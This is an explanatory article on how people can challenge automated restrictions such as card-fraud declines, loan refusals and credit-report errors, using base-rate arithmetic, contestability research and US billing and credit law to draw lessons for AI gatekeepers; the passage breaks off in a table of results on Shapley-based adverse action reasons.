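# Challenging automated restrictions: lessons from card-fraud blocks, credit refusals and credit disputes for AI gatekeepers

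## How automated restrictions work and what can be challenged

An automated restriction is a refusal, block, suspension or closure that software imposes on a person because of an estimated risk. Banks and lenders have used such software for decades to stop card fraud and decide who gets credit, and online platforms use it to suspend accounts. More recently, the software may be an AI gatekeeper, an AI system that decides whether a person can use a service, an account or an AI model. All these systems sometimes restrict the wrong person, and a challenge process lets that person show the error and have the firm correct it.

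A process for challenging restrictions has to handle different errors differently. Suppose three things happen to Ruth in the same month. Her bank's fraud software declines her card as she pays for a hotel abroad. A lender refuses her a loan because its model puts her chance of default too high, although all its figures about her are accurate. She also orders her credit report and finds a debt that belongs to another woman with the same name.

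At the hotel desk, the bank only needs to know whether Ruth herself is paying, and she can confirm that in seconds. A careful answer next week would come too late to help her. She has nothing similar to confirm for the loan, so she has to learn why the lender refused and then argue that its model misjudges her or that the lender requires too much certainty. To resolve the stray debt, someone has to compare the entry with the original account. The credit bureau that compiled the report probably cannot do that alone, because the entry came from a lender or debt collector, known as a furnisher.

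### Scores, thresholds and false positives

Card blocks and loan refusals work in much the same way. Software turns data about a payment or an applicant into a risk score, then compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to impose a restriction. *Fraud scores explained*, by the payments company Stripe, describes the usual arrangement, in which payments with low scores pass, those above the threshold are automatically declined, and those in between go to a human reviewer or prompt a further check. A sample record in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* shows a blocked payment with a risk score of 92. The recorded reason, that the payment had the highest risk level, only restates the score in words. Credit scores usually run the other way, with a high number meaning low risk, so the lender refuses applicants who score below the threshold.

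The scores of honest and fraudulent payments overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. If the bank lowers the threshold, the software stops more fraud but also produces more false positives, which are restrictions on people who did not pose the risk. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) lists investigation and a worse experience for cardholders as consequences of false positives. Stripe advises businesses that issue cards to set the threshold based on tests on their own data and their own tolerance for risk, so the threshold is partly a business decision.

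The share of blocks that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the risk is real. Suppose a bank screens 10 million payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent, and its software blocks 80% of the fraudulent payments and 0.2% of the honest ones. It then correctly blocks 8,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent payments and wrongly blocks 19,980 of the 9,990,000 honest ones. Its precision, the share of restricted cases in which the risk was real, is 8,000 out of 27,980, or about 29%. About seven in ten blocked payments are therefore honest, even though the software lets 99.8% of honest payments through.

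In general, with base rate *b*, share of real cases caught *r*, and share of harmless cases restricted *f*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, catching more of the fraud barely improves precision. In the example, software that caught every fraud would still have a precision of only 33%. To be right in half its blocks while catching 80% of fraud, the bank would have to cut *f* from 0.2% to about 0.08%.

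Anyone who concludes from the 99.8% figure that a blocked person is guilty commits the base-rate fallacy. Security engineers know this fallacy well from network monitoring. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) points out that even a small false-alarm rate there produces a huge number of false alarms, each of which an analyst must examine. The paper cites a review rate of 12 alerts an hour, at which the 27,980 blocks in the example would take more than 2,300 hours to review.

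The next table varies the example, always for 10 million payments.

| Base rate | Fraud caught | Honest payments blocked | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 19,980 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.5% | 9,000 | 49,950 | 15% |
| 0.015% | 80% | 0.2% | 1,200 | 19,997 | 6% |
| 0.255% | 80% | 0.2% | 20,400 | 19,949 | 51% |

The second row uses invented figures to show the effect of a stricter threshold. It stops 1,000 more frauds but blocks 29,970 more honest payments, about thirty for each extra fraud stopped. The blocks that a stricter threshold adds are much less accurate than the blocks as a whole, which is hard to see in an overall average.

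The third row uses a real base rate. In their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put fraud at between 0.014% and 0.016% of card payments by number from 2022 to 2024, and at 0.033% by value in 2024. These figures presumably leave out attempts that banks stopped in time, so the rate that screening software faces is likely to be somewhat higher. In the same report, card fraud rates were about seventeen times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area than for domestic payments. The last row multiplies the 0.015% by seventeen, and precision rises to about one half with the same software, which means that about half of the flagged payments would still be legitimate. A bank therefore has a reason to be warier of Ruth's hotel than of her local supermarket.

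A block is weak evidence against the person blocked, so an appeals reviewer who assumes the system had good grounds will usually be wrong. But releasing everyone who objects would also be a mistake, because 8,000 of the blocked payments in the first row of the table are fraudulent, and the people behind them can complain too.

### Four things a person can dispute

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) express the decision as a formula in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Adapted to restrictions, the rule is to restrict if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *x̃* is the data on file about the person, *p̂* is the model's estimate of the risk given those data, and *τ* is the threshold. Ruth can dispute any of the three, or object to the firm using such a formula on her at all.

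A person can challenge **the facts** behind a decision, because the data on file may be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an employment status that has changed, duplicate entries in a credit history, and public records about a namesake, which is the problem with the debt in Ruth's case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a woman named Aisha who is refused a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high on the bank's records. Those records might contain a clerical error or be out of date. Such challenges are the hardest for a firm to resist, because if the person proves the true facts and the firm's own model gives a different answer on them, the firm can defend its refusal only by casting doubt on its model.

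An inference can be challenged because accurate facts can still lead to a false conclusion about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man named Yaojun because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. That pattern may hold for most vegans but not for Yaojun, who has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron.

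Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two errors that an appeals desk could easily confuse. The model may misjudge the risk that the data on file support, or it may judge that risk correctly and the person may still be one of those who would have repaid or who never cheated. The second error involves no fault in the software. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on government systems, includes it in a list of ways decisions go wrong, since a probabilistic tool produces some errors even when everyone has done everything properly. Many of the 19,980 honest payers above could be in this position. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with the data or the code has therefore not shown that the restriction was right. These people need facts that the system never considered, such as the drafts and notes with which a student answers a charge of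 cheating, or Ruth's confirmation that she is standing at the hotel desk.

**The rule or threshold.** In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) gives the example of an applicant who scores 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80. The applicant could dispute the inference by arguing that the score should have been higher, or dispute the rule by arguing that 0.80 is an unreasonable threshold. The rule also determines which factors may count. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and failed to get low-skill service jobs after employers' software weighed his personality test results. The lawsuit over his rejections included the claim that those results had no bearing on the work. Sometimes programmers encode a sound rule incorrectly, a problem that Landau and colleagues also list.

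Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes over thresholds because they want to hold firms to the firms' own standards. That makes sense for a negotiation over one decision, but it leaves out a lot, because the threshold determines how many honest people the system blocks. Still, an appeals clerk can seldom grant such a challenge, because a new threshold changes the outcome for thousands of other people, some of them fraudsters.

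**The use of the system.** Finally, a person may argue that no such system should decide the matter. Huang and Grote treat this as a question of justification, separate from contestability, which for them concerns a single decision. The burden of proof also differs, since developers and the firms that deploy a model must show that it is reliable, whereas a person who contests a decision must find the error in it. The two kinds of challenge can overlap. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how Houston's school district used a statistical score of teachers' performance to end contracts, while the company behind the score kept its method secret. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that this violated due process, since nobody could meaningfully challenge a dismissal without knowing the method. Their complaint began with individual dismissals and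 became an objection to how the district used the system.

Policy documents sometimes define the grounds for a challenge differently from Huang and Grote. Australia's proposed AI ethics framework of 2019 promised people a way to challenge the "use or output of the algorithm". In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller analysed 65 responses to the proposal and found that many wanted people to be able to challenge training data, design and effects on whole groups as well. Several respondents doubted that individuals could manage such a challenge. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) distinguishes between challenges to a model's output, to its reasoning about one case, and to the model as a whole. This scheme has no separate category for a wrong input, so it is an awkward fit for a case like Ruth's debt.

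### Contestation and recourse

Contestation means arguing that a decision was wrong and should be reversed, while recourse means changing one's own circumstances so that a later decision is favourable. A lender offers recourse when it tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. In giving this advice, the lender assumes that the refusal was correct, as it will be for many applicants.

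Software that looked for the easiest way to improve Ruth's credit standing might well tell her to pay off the debt, which would be absurd because the debt is someone else's. Even where the facts are right, people need different information to contest a decision than to get a better result next time. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The first fact gives him something to work on, but only the second gives him grounds to demand that the employer revoke its decision. An employer that may choose which fact to tell him has a strong incentive to choose the first.

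Computer scientists use "recourse" in the narrow sense given here, lawyers use it to mean righting a wrong, and the Australian proposal used "recourse mechanisms" to mean avenues of appeal. A firm that promises recourse can therefore deliver either the narrow kind or a way to challenge the decision. The person affected often cannot tell which they need until they know what the decision was based on.

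### The statutes and the steps of a challenge

Most of the working models for contestation come from American laws passed between 1970 and 1978. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people the right to dispute inaccurate information in their credit reports. By then, large computers had made it feasible to collect data on individuals in bulk, as Bellovin recounts in *Case Study*. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first dealt only with discrimination by sex or marital status, according to Rohner's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* added the right to specific reasons for a refusal, which took effect a year later. The Fair Credit Billing Act, also of 1974, covers disputed charges on credit accounts, as the credit bureau Experian explains in *What Is the Fair Credit Billing Act?*. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers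 debit cards and other electronic transfers.

Stewart describes a challenge as a chain. The person needs reasons, then evidence, then a forum, then standards by which the forum decides, then a remedy, and a break at any link stops the whole thing. For card payments that chain begins too late, because the loss of access does harm before anyone has given a reason. It also ends too early for a firm that wants to know about the errors nobody reported. A fuller sequence runs like this:

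1. **Restoring access.** The firm lifts the restriction or returns disputed money quickly, as when a bank releases a card after the customer confirms a payment.
2. **Stating reasons.** The firm tells the person why it acted. For credit in the US it does so in an adverse action notice, the statement that a lender must send after refusing credit or worsening its terms.
3. **Supplying evidence.** The person gets the data and the means to test those reasons.
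4. **Investigating.** Someone checks the disputed record against its source. Credit bureaus call this a reinvestigation.
5. **Reviewing.** A human being with the authority to change the outcome looks at the case afresh.
6. **Enforcing.** A regulator, ombudsman or court steps in when the firm will not correct itself.
7. **Measuring.** The firm, or somebody watching it, counts the errors, including those that never led to an appeal.

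A designer also has to decide how much evidence a person must provide at each step. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. To start a review, they require only evidence of a serious possibility of error. At a precision of 29%, most flags are wrong, so an honest customer's bare denial arguably comes close to meeting that lower standard. A fraudster's denial looks the same, which is why firms are reluctant to give reasons and evidence freely.

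## Restoring access quickly: card-fraud blocks and disputed charges

A bank can lift the block on Ruth's card without giving her a reason or asking for documents. It texts the phone number it already holds for her to ask whether she is making the payment. A thief who has only her card number never sees that message, so a "yes" from her phone is much better evidence than a bare denial of fraud.

### From decline to retry

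Galileo's *Two-Way Messaging Service for Payment Risk Platform*, a manual from a company that processes card payments, describes one such service. At Ruth's hotel it would work like this:

1. The hotel's card terminal sends an authorisation request, which asks the bank or its processor to approve the payment.
2. Software scores the payment and checks it against the bank's fraud rules, all in a fraction of a second.
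3. The payment triggers a rule, so the software declines it. For some rules the software may freeze the whole card.
4. Ruth gets a text asking whether she attempted the payment, and the system waits for a reply.
5. She answers "YES". The system temporarily allows the payment and texts her to try again.
6. The clerk runs the card a second time, and the software approves the payment.

If Ruth answers "NO", the system freezes the card at once so that the thief cannot try another shop. If she does not answer, the system follows the rule the bank chose when it set up the service, which determines whether silence counts against the customer. It might send a second text, for example, or remove a temporary block.

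The original payment stays declined, and Ruth's "yes" only allows a new one. That is good enough at a hotel desk, but someone buying the last ticket to a concert may lose it before they can pay again.

Galileo also uses the replies to train its fraud model. It warns in its manual that without a reply, a bank could decline "legitimate transactions that are correctly flagged as high-risk". A better model would reduce the number of such cases, but the bank would still need the customer's answer to settle the rest.

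### What a wrong decline costs

One of the more detailed public tests of a better model is now almost a decade old. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, worked with about three years of records from the Spanish bank BBVA, covering 7.1 million cards and 903.7 million payments. The bank had 122,913 reports of fraudulent use of a card number, which makes the fraud share about 0.014%. (The paper's text puts it below 0.002%, but that contradicts its own table.)

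As far as the researchers knew, BBVA's existing system scored each payment only on its own details. Their model also used the card's history, such as the average amount spent, the usual time between payments and the number of countries and merchants involved. They trained it on 2.66 million payments, used another 326,000 to set the threshold, and tested it on a separate 1.852 million.

| System | Honest payments flagged | Precision | Frauds missed | Bank's estimated loss |
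|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 12% | 4,741 | €444,560 |
| New model, first threshold | 53,592 | 41% | 5,247 | €678,283 |
| New model, adjusted for payment size | 133,254 | 22% | 4,729 | €255,066 |

The paper's headline result, a 54% cut in false positives (155,870 fewer), comes from the last row, where precision is 22%. The 41% precision it reports is for the first threshold.

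The researchers did not stop at 41% because that version, shown in the middle row, would have cost the bank more than the old system. It flagged the fewest honest payments by far but missed expensive frauds. The researchers then multiplied each score by the payment amount, which made the software more likely to flag large purchases. This cut the bank's estimated loss by about €423,000 but flagged 79,662 more honest payments, a saving of roughly €5 for each additional honest payment flagged.

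The test used only cards with at least one fraudulent payment, so 2.3% of the payments were fraudulent, about 170 times the share in the full data. Precision would be lower among ordinary cards unless the software also flagged far fewer of their honest payments. The researchers also used only past records and left a trial on live payments for later.

The cost estimates are more useful because they show how little a wrongly blocked payment costs the bank. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of these payments would go through on a second try and that the bank would lose its 1.75% fee on the rest. Under the existing system, that comes to an average of about €1.10 for each wrongly blocked payment, compared with €26 for each missed fraud. At those average costs, the bank saves money by blocking any payment with more than a 4% chance of being fraudulent, even though 24 out of 25 payments with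 a 4% risk are honest.

The same assumptions imply that the average wrongly blocked payment was worth about €126. The shop may lose that sale and the customer may go without the goods, but the bank's €1.10 includes neither loss. It also leaves out customers who switch to another bank. Wedge and colleagues cite a 2015 report by the research firm Javelin in which 26% of shoppers bought less from a merchant after a decline and 32% stopped buying there. Javelin also estimated that about one customer in six had had a valid payment declined in the past year.

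Recent figures come mainly from the payments industry. The trade publisher PYMNTS puts its main finding in the title of *56% of Consumers Have Faced a False Payment Decline* (2026), but its survey is too different from Javelin's to show whether the problem has grown. *False declines become hidden profit killer for SA banks* (Malinga, 2026) reports an estimate by BPC, which sells payment technology, that South African banks could be losing $160,000 a year in card fees through false declines. BPC has a commercial reason to make the problem look large, yet $160,000 is a very small sum for a bank. If the estimate is roughly right, lost fees alone will not persuade many banks to treat wrongly blocked customers better.

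### Why the quick question works, and where it fails

The text message costs the bank almost nothing, and it works mainly because Ruth knows the answer better than anyone at the bank can. Banks also employ analysts to examine alerts around the clock, but Wedge and colleagues estimate that this improves the false positive rate by perhaps 5%, at a high labour cost.

The bank can also limit its losses if it wrongly trusts her answer, because it allows the payment only for a short time and can freeze the card again if another suspicious payment follows. It earns no fee on a sale that falls through, so it gains at least a little by letting honest customers pay. A lender is in a harder position because, once it has paid out the money, it cannot simply cancel the loan when the borrower stops paying.

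Even for card payments the method has gaps. The first arises when a customer confirms a payment and the software declines it again. Awasthi (2026), in *Your bank's AI just blocked your payment*, asks what a customer can do about such a block. The main US rules on payment errors offer very little, because they deal with payments that went through. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) credit-card rule, *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a billing error is essentially something wrong on a statement, and a declined payment never appears on one. The equivalent CFPB debit-card rule, *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, lets customers ask for information about a transfer, but no transfer takes place when a payment is declined. Neither rule therefore requires the bank to explain the block or sets a deadline for lifting it.

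The customer must also be reachable at the number on file. Galileo's clients must supply a valid number for each cardholder and obtain consent to send the texts. Someone who has changed numbers or is using a foreign SIM card will not see the text. Travellers are likely to have this problem often, since their payments look unusual and their usual number may not work. If a bank offers only the text, they are left with a declined card and no quick way to restore access. The bank therefore needs a second route, such as a staffed phone line that can verify customers by other means.

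Even a quick "yes" shows only that someone with access to the phone wanted the payment to go through. A criminal who has taken over the number, or tricked its owner into passing messages along, can lift the block as easily as Ruth can. This is a good reason to keep the allowance short and limit it to that payment.

Scams are harder to deal with because the real customer answers truthfully. Suppose Ruth tries to pay for a holiday cottage that does not exist. The software flags the payment, the bank asks whether she attempted it, and she says yes. The bank then releases a payment that the software was right to stop. To catch the scam, the bank would have to ask about the seller, for example how she found the cottage and whether anyone had told her what to say if the bank contacted her.

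Confirming the payment may also weaken her rights afterwards. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorised use as use by someone other than the cardholder, and Ruth made this payment herself. If she used a credit card, she can still object that the seller never delivered what she paid for, which counts as a billing error. The list of errors for debit cards doesn't include non-delivery.

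The quick question may not work for purchases by AI agents, since the customer may not know the answer. If Ruth has told an agent to book a hotel when the price drops and it does so three weeks later, she may not recognise the payment when the bank asks about it. Chargebacks911 (2026), a dispute-software company, argues that the card networks built their dispute systems on the assumption that a human decided to buy. With an agent, the bank would need to know whether the purchase was within the permission Ruth gave, and most merchants, according to the company, cannot prove that. It recommends that firms record the scope of the permission when the customer grants it and log what the agent then does. The advice seems sound, although the company sells software that does this.

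Agents also make fraud scoring harder, because fraud models were trained to recognise human shoppers and agents behave differently. The trade magazine The Green Sheet reports that false declines are rising as a result, and that they do not show up as disputed charges. American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, but this does not help a customer whose agent is declined while trying to make the right purchase.

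### Disputing a charge

Ruth has much stronger rights over a payment that went through. Suppose she finds a $400 charge from an electronics shop she has never visited. What happens next depends on whether the charge is on her credit card or debit card.

With a credit card, she has not yet paid the $400 and can withhold it while the bank investigates. She must write to the bank within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The bank must acknowledge her letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is sooner. Until then, it cannot try to collect the $400 or report her as delinquent for not paying it. It also cannot restrict or close her account solely because she used this right in good faith. It can still count the $400 against her credit limit and tell a credit bureau that the amount is in dispute.

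Under the official commentary on the rule, a customer who disputes a $2 item on a $300 bill and pays the other $298 on time keeps her interest-free period on the undisputed purchases, even if the bank later decides that the $2 charge was correct.

With a debit card, the $400 has already left Ruth's account. She can report the error by phone, and the bank then has 10 business days to reach a decision. If it needs longer, it must give her provisional credit by that deadline, returning the money while it continues to investigate. It must let her use this money freely, but it may hold back up to $50 if it has reason to believe that a thief made the payment. Once it has credited her account, the bank generally has up to 45 days from her report to finish, or 90 days for a debit-card purchase from a merchant.

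| | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report the error | 60 days from the statement, in writing | 60 days from the statement, by phone or in writing |
| Time for the bank to decide | Two billing cycles, at most 90 days | 10 business days; with provisional credit, 45 days, or 90 for purchases from merchants |
| The money meanwhile | The customer withholds it | The bank returns it after 10 business days if still investigating |
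| Most that a customer can lose to a thief | $50, or nothing if the thief used only the card number | $50 or $500 depending on how fast she reports a lost card; possibly more if she ignores her statements |

Quick reporting limits a customer's losses from debit-card fraud. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it can lose at most $50, and one who reports it later can lose up to $500. In an example from Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a thief takes $100 and the owner reports the theft in time, so the bank can hold her liable for no more than $50. A customer who leaves a fraudulent payment on her statement unreported for more than 60 days may have to bear all later thefts that the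 bank can show a timely report would have prevented, with no upper limit.

In a debit dispute, the bank must show that the customer authorised the payment, and if it cannot, it must treat the payment as unauthorised. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, adds that the bank cannot delay its investigation while waiting for information from her, such as a police report. But it can require written confirmation of a complaint made by phone, and if she does not send it within 10 business days, the bank no longer owes her provisional credit. A customer who does not know about this condition could easily lose that credit, which is the most valuable part of her protection.

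If the bank decides against Ruth, it must explain its findings in writing and give her copies of the documents it relied on if she asks. It can then take back the provisional credit, but it must tell her the date and amount. For five business days after that notice, it must also keep paying her cheques and regular transfers as if the money were still there, without overdraft charges. Otherwise, if a customer had spent the credit on rent, her next few payments could bounce.

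The credit-card rule is especially strict about deadlines. If the bank does not resolve a dispute in time, it generally has to credit the disputed amount to the customer, and it cannot take the credit back later, even if it finds evidence that the charge was correct. A bank that ignores a complaint therefore generally loses the disputed amount. In many appeals systems, by contrast, delay helps the firm, because the restriction stays in place and the person may give up.

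### What the billing law gets right, and what merchants say

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) compares schemes for challenging decisions by whether they use precise rules or broad standards, and whether they concentrate on procedure or also give people substantive rights. The US billing law has precise rules and gives people substantive rights, such as the $50 limit on losses and the right to withhold a disputed amount. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but leaves it largely undefined. In 2021 regulators had still given firms little guidance on how to implement it.

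Precise rules make it easy to see whether a firm has complied. Ruth can check on a calendar whether her bank has missed the 90-day limit, without a lawyer to argue about what a "reasonable" time would be. But lawmakers can write such rules only for questions they have foreseen, and the billing law leaves out some important ones. Neither a declined payment nor the poor quality of goods the customer has accepted counts as a billing error.

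The law works as well as it does partly because the card networks built a cheap system for settling disputes between banks and merchants. If the bank accepts Ruth's claim, it can take the payment back from the merchant, which is known as a chargeback. *Private Dispute Resolution in the Card Context* (Morriss and Korosec, 2005) describes how this works when a cardholder denies making a purchase. The network's rules specify what information each side must produce and by when, and use payments and penalties to encourage prompt compliance. Often the dispute ends as soon as the merchant finds the receipt or fails to find it.

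Most such disputes took weeks, and even one that went to arbitration lasted about five months at most, without lawyers. For comparison, Morriss and Korosec cite a fixed-fee plan that charged $6,000 just to assess a lawsuit and file the first complaint. They admire the card system and propose it as a model for the courts, and one of them was an executive in the payments industry. The system is fast mainly because a receipt can settle whether a purchase took place. That calls for caution in applying it to AI gatekeepers, since a dispute over whether a model has judged somebody fairly can't be settled with a receipt.

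*The Fair Credit Billing Act, and your warning*, a blog post by the vendor Redo, says merchants complain most often that customers go to the bank without contacting the shop first. The post says the law deliberately allows this, and the official commentary says that a customer whose goods never arrived can go straight to the bank. This is reasonable because the merchant has the order and delivery records, while the customer may be dealing with a shop that no longer answers its email.

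A more serious complaint is that some customers dispute charges dishonestly, denying that they bought goods they received and keeping both the goods and the money. The rules give banks some ways to catch this, such as comparing the purchase with the customer's earlier spending, checking where the goods went and asking for a signed statement. A bank cannot reject a claim merely because the customer refuses one of its requests, but it can end the investigation if she will not help and it has no other evidence of an error. The merchant can also contest the chargeback with its own evidence.

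This answer is only partly convincing, because a bank is also free to grant a claim without investigating it. If it then recovers the money through a chargeback, the merchant pays for the bank's failure to investigate. Mastercard's 2025 report on chargebacks, cited by Chargebacks911, forecasts 324 million a year by 2028, up 24% from 2025. That total includes both honest and dishonest disputes, so it doesn't show how common abuse is. It still suggests that a scheme that is easy for honest customers to use will need some check on dishonest ones, and that whoever does the checking should bear part of the cost of mistakes.

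### Who bears the loss while a challenge is open

Every challenge process has to decide who bears the loss until the challenge is resolved. A customer who disputes a credit-card charge keeps her money in the meantime. If she disputes a debit charge, she can be without the money for 10 business days before the bank has to return it. When software declines a payment, she and the merchant bear nearly all of the loss, and they usually aren't compensated even if the decline was a mistake.

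A designer can make this choice explicit. Let *q* be the probability that a person who objects really does pose the risk, *H* the harm that waiting does to an honest person, and *L* the loss if a dishonest person gets access in the meantime. Restoring access during the investigation does more good than harm when

(1 − *q*)*H* > *qL*.

Suppose one objector in five is dishonest and each of them could steal $500. Restoring access immediately is then worthwhile if waiting would cost an honest person more than $125. If the bank caps the restored access at $100, this threshold falls to $25. If it also asks for confirmation by text message, and that brings the dishonest share down to one in twenty, the threshold falls to about $5. Nearly all honest customers whose card was declined in a foreign city would lose at least that much. These invented numbers show why the text message and the temporary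 allowance work well together, since the message reduces the dishonest share, *q*, and the allowance reduces the possible loss, *L*.

The formula gives the right answer only if whoever applies it counts the whole of *H*. On the BBVA figures, a bank that considers only its own lost fees would put *H* at €1.10 and keep most people waiting. Provisional credit gives the bank its own reason to hurry, because once it has returned $400 to Ruth, it is out of pocket until it finishes its investigation. A bank that declines a payment has no comparable incentive, but a lawmaker could create one by making the bank pay a fixed sum for each wrong decline it fails to reverse within, say, an hour of the customer's confirmation.

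Provisional relief is easiest to give when the firm can take it back. If Ruth turns out to have bought the electronics herself, the bank can debit the $400 again, though it may lose the money if she has emptied the account by then. Unblocking a card that might be stolen is riskier, because a thief could spend the available money within minutes. In that case the bank can restore partial access. For instance, it can approve the hotel charge that Ruth has confirmed but keep blocking cash withdrawals until she has spoken to someone at the bank.

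## Stating the reasons for a refusal: adverse action notices

Ruth needs to know what counted against her before she can challenge her loan refusal, so a quick text message can't settle it. US law requires the lender to tell her in an adverse action notice.

### What the lender must send

The main requirements are in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a section of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision, and 30 days to give notice after taking adverse action on an existing account. A refusal notice must generally be in writing. It must state what the lender did, the lender's name and address, the Act's ban on discrimination and the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance. It must also either list the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can have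 them within 30 days if she asks within 60. Some applicants will never ask, so a lender that chooses the second option probably gives its reasons to fewer people.

A lender must state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. It can't just say that Ruth fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Stripe's sample record, which explained a blocked payment by its high risk level, would not meet this requirement.

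The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". If the age of Ruth's car was a main factor, the lender must list it, even if she can't see what its age has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The rule doesn't fix the number of reasons, though the commentary says more than four are unlikely to help. If the lender uses both a score and a human reviewer, the reasons must come from the stage that Ruth failed.

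If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to say that it relied on outside information and to disclose any credit score it used. The lender must list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, and under the commentary, listing them does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal. Ruth's card balances may have lowered her score the most, for example, while the lender turned her down because her income was too low for the loan. The CFPB's sample forms cover both laws, so one letter may give her both a list of score factors and a list of reasons for the refusal.

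### Three uses for one list

*Feature ResponsivenessScores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives three purposes for adverse action notices: exposing discrimination, exposing wrong data, and showing people how to qualify later. Congress had at least two of these in mind in 1976. A Senate report from that year, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, argued that lenders who know they must explain a decision are less likely to discriminate. It also said that refused applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient".

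Each purpose calls for a somewhat different list of reasons. To expose discrimination, the lender has to name whatever weighed most in the decision, even if it is embarrassing. To expose wrong data, it should name any entry whose correction would reverse the decision. An applicant who wants to qualify next year needs to know which factors she can change by then, so the age of her oldest account is of little use. In practice, lenders send one short list, and how well it serves each purpose depends on how they compute it.

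### From a score to four reasons

Suppose Ruth's lender uses a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The pass mark is 180 and Ruth scores 140. To find the principal reasons for refusing her, the lender compares her points on each factor with those of other applicants. The commentary suggests using either the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark or the average for all applicants. The table uses invented figures for the first average and for a much stronger applicant.

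| Factor | Ruth's points | Average just above the pass mark | Points lost | Strong applicant | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances relative to limits | 20 | 44 | 24 | 55 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 31 | 16 | 60 | 45 |
| Recent applications for credit | 22 | 28 | 6 | 35 | 13 |
| Payment history | 52 | 55 | 3 | 90 | 38 |
| Time in current job | 31 | 32 | 1 | 50 | 19 |
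| Total | 140 | 190 | 50 | 290 | 150 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, Ruth lost the most points on her card balances, followed by the length of her credit history, her recent applications and her payment history. The lender would list those four factors in the notice.

A scorecard is easy to explain because each factor adds its points separately. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so the lender needs a way to divide the shared effects among the factors. Many lenders use Shapley values, an idea from game theory. The calculation starts from the comparison applicant and switches the factors to Ruth's values one at a time, recording how many points the score drops with each switch. The drop can depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages over every possible order (120 for five factors).

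On the scorecard the order makes no difference, and each Shapley value is the number of points lost in the table. Now suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a model that still gives 140 points to Ruth and 190 to the average applicant just above the pass mark. In this model, high card balances alone lower the score by 8 points and a short history alone doesn't lower it, but the two together lower it by 40. If the balances switch first, they take off 8 points and the history then takes off 32. If the history switches first, it takes off nothing and the balances then take off 40. The averages are 24 for balances and 16 for history, the same as on the scorecard, so the lender would send Ruth the same notice.

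But if she paid her balances down to the comparison applicant's level, her score would rise to 164 on the scorecard, and the lender would refuse her again. Under the new model it would reach 180, and she would get the loan. She can't tell from the notice which would happen.

The listed reasons also depend on the comparison applicant, even when Ruth's application and the scorecard stay the same. Compared with the strong applicant in the table, Ruth loses the most points on the length of her history. Her payment history moves up from fourth place to second, and time in her current job replaces recent applications on the list. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of its two examples, so a lender that used the strong applicant might find its notice harder to defend.

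### Reasons that cannot help

Cheon and colleagues measured how often Shapley-based reasons would help people qualify. They trained models on three public datasets of borrowers to predict who would repay. The models included logistic regression, which resembles a scorecard, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For each person a model refused, they listed the four factors with the highest scores from SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values. They then checked whether changing any one of the four would have led to approval, excluding impossible changes such as becoming younger.

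The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Dataset and model | Refused people whom one change could help | Refused people whom no change could help | Refused people given only reasons that could not help on their own | Among those whom one change could help, share given no such reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity data (5,842 people), logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.2% | 77.3% | 45% |
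| The same, XGBoost | 25.3% | 53.1% | 82.3% | 30% |
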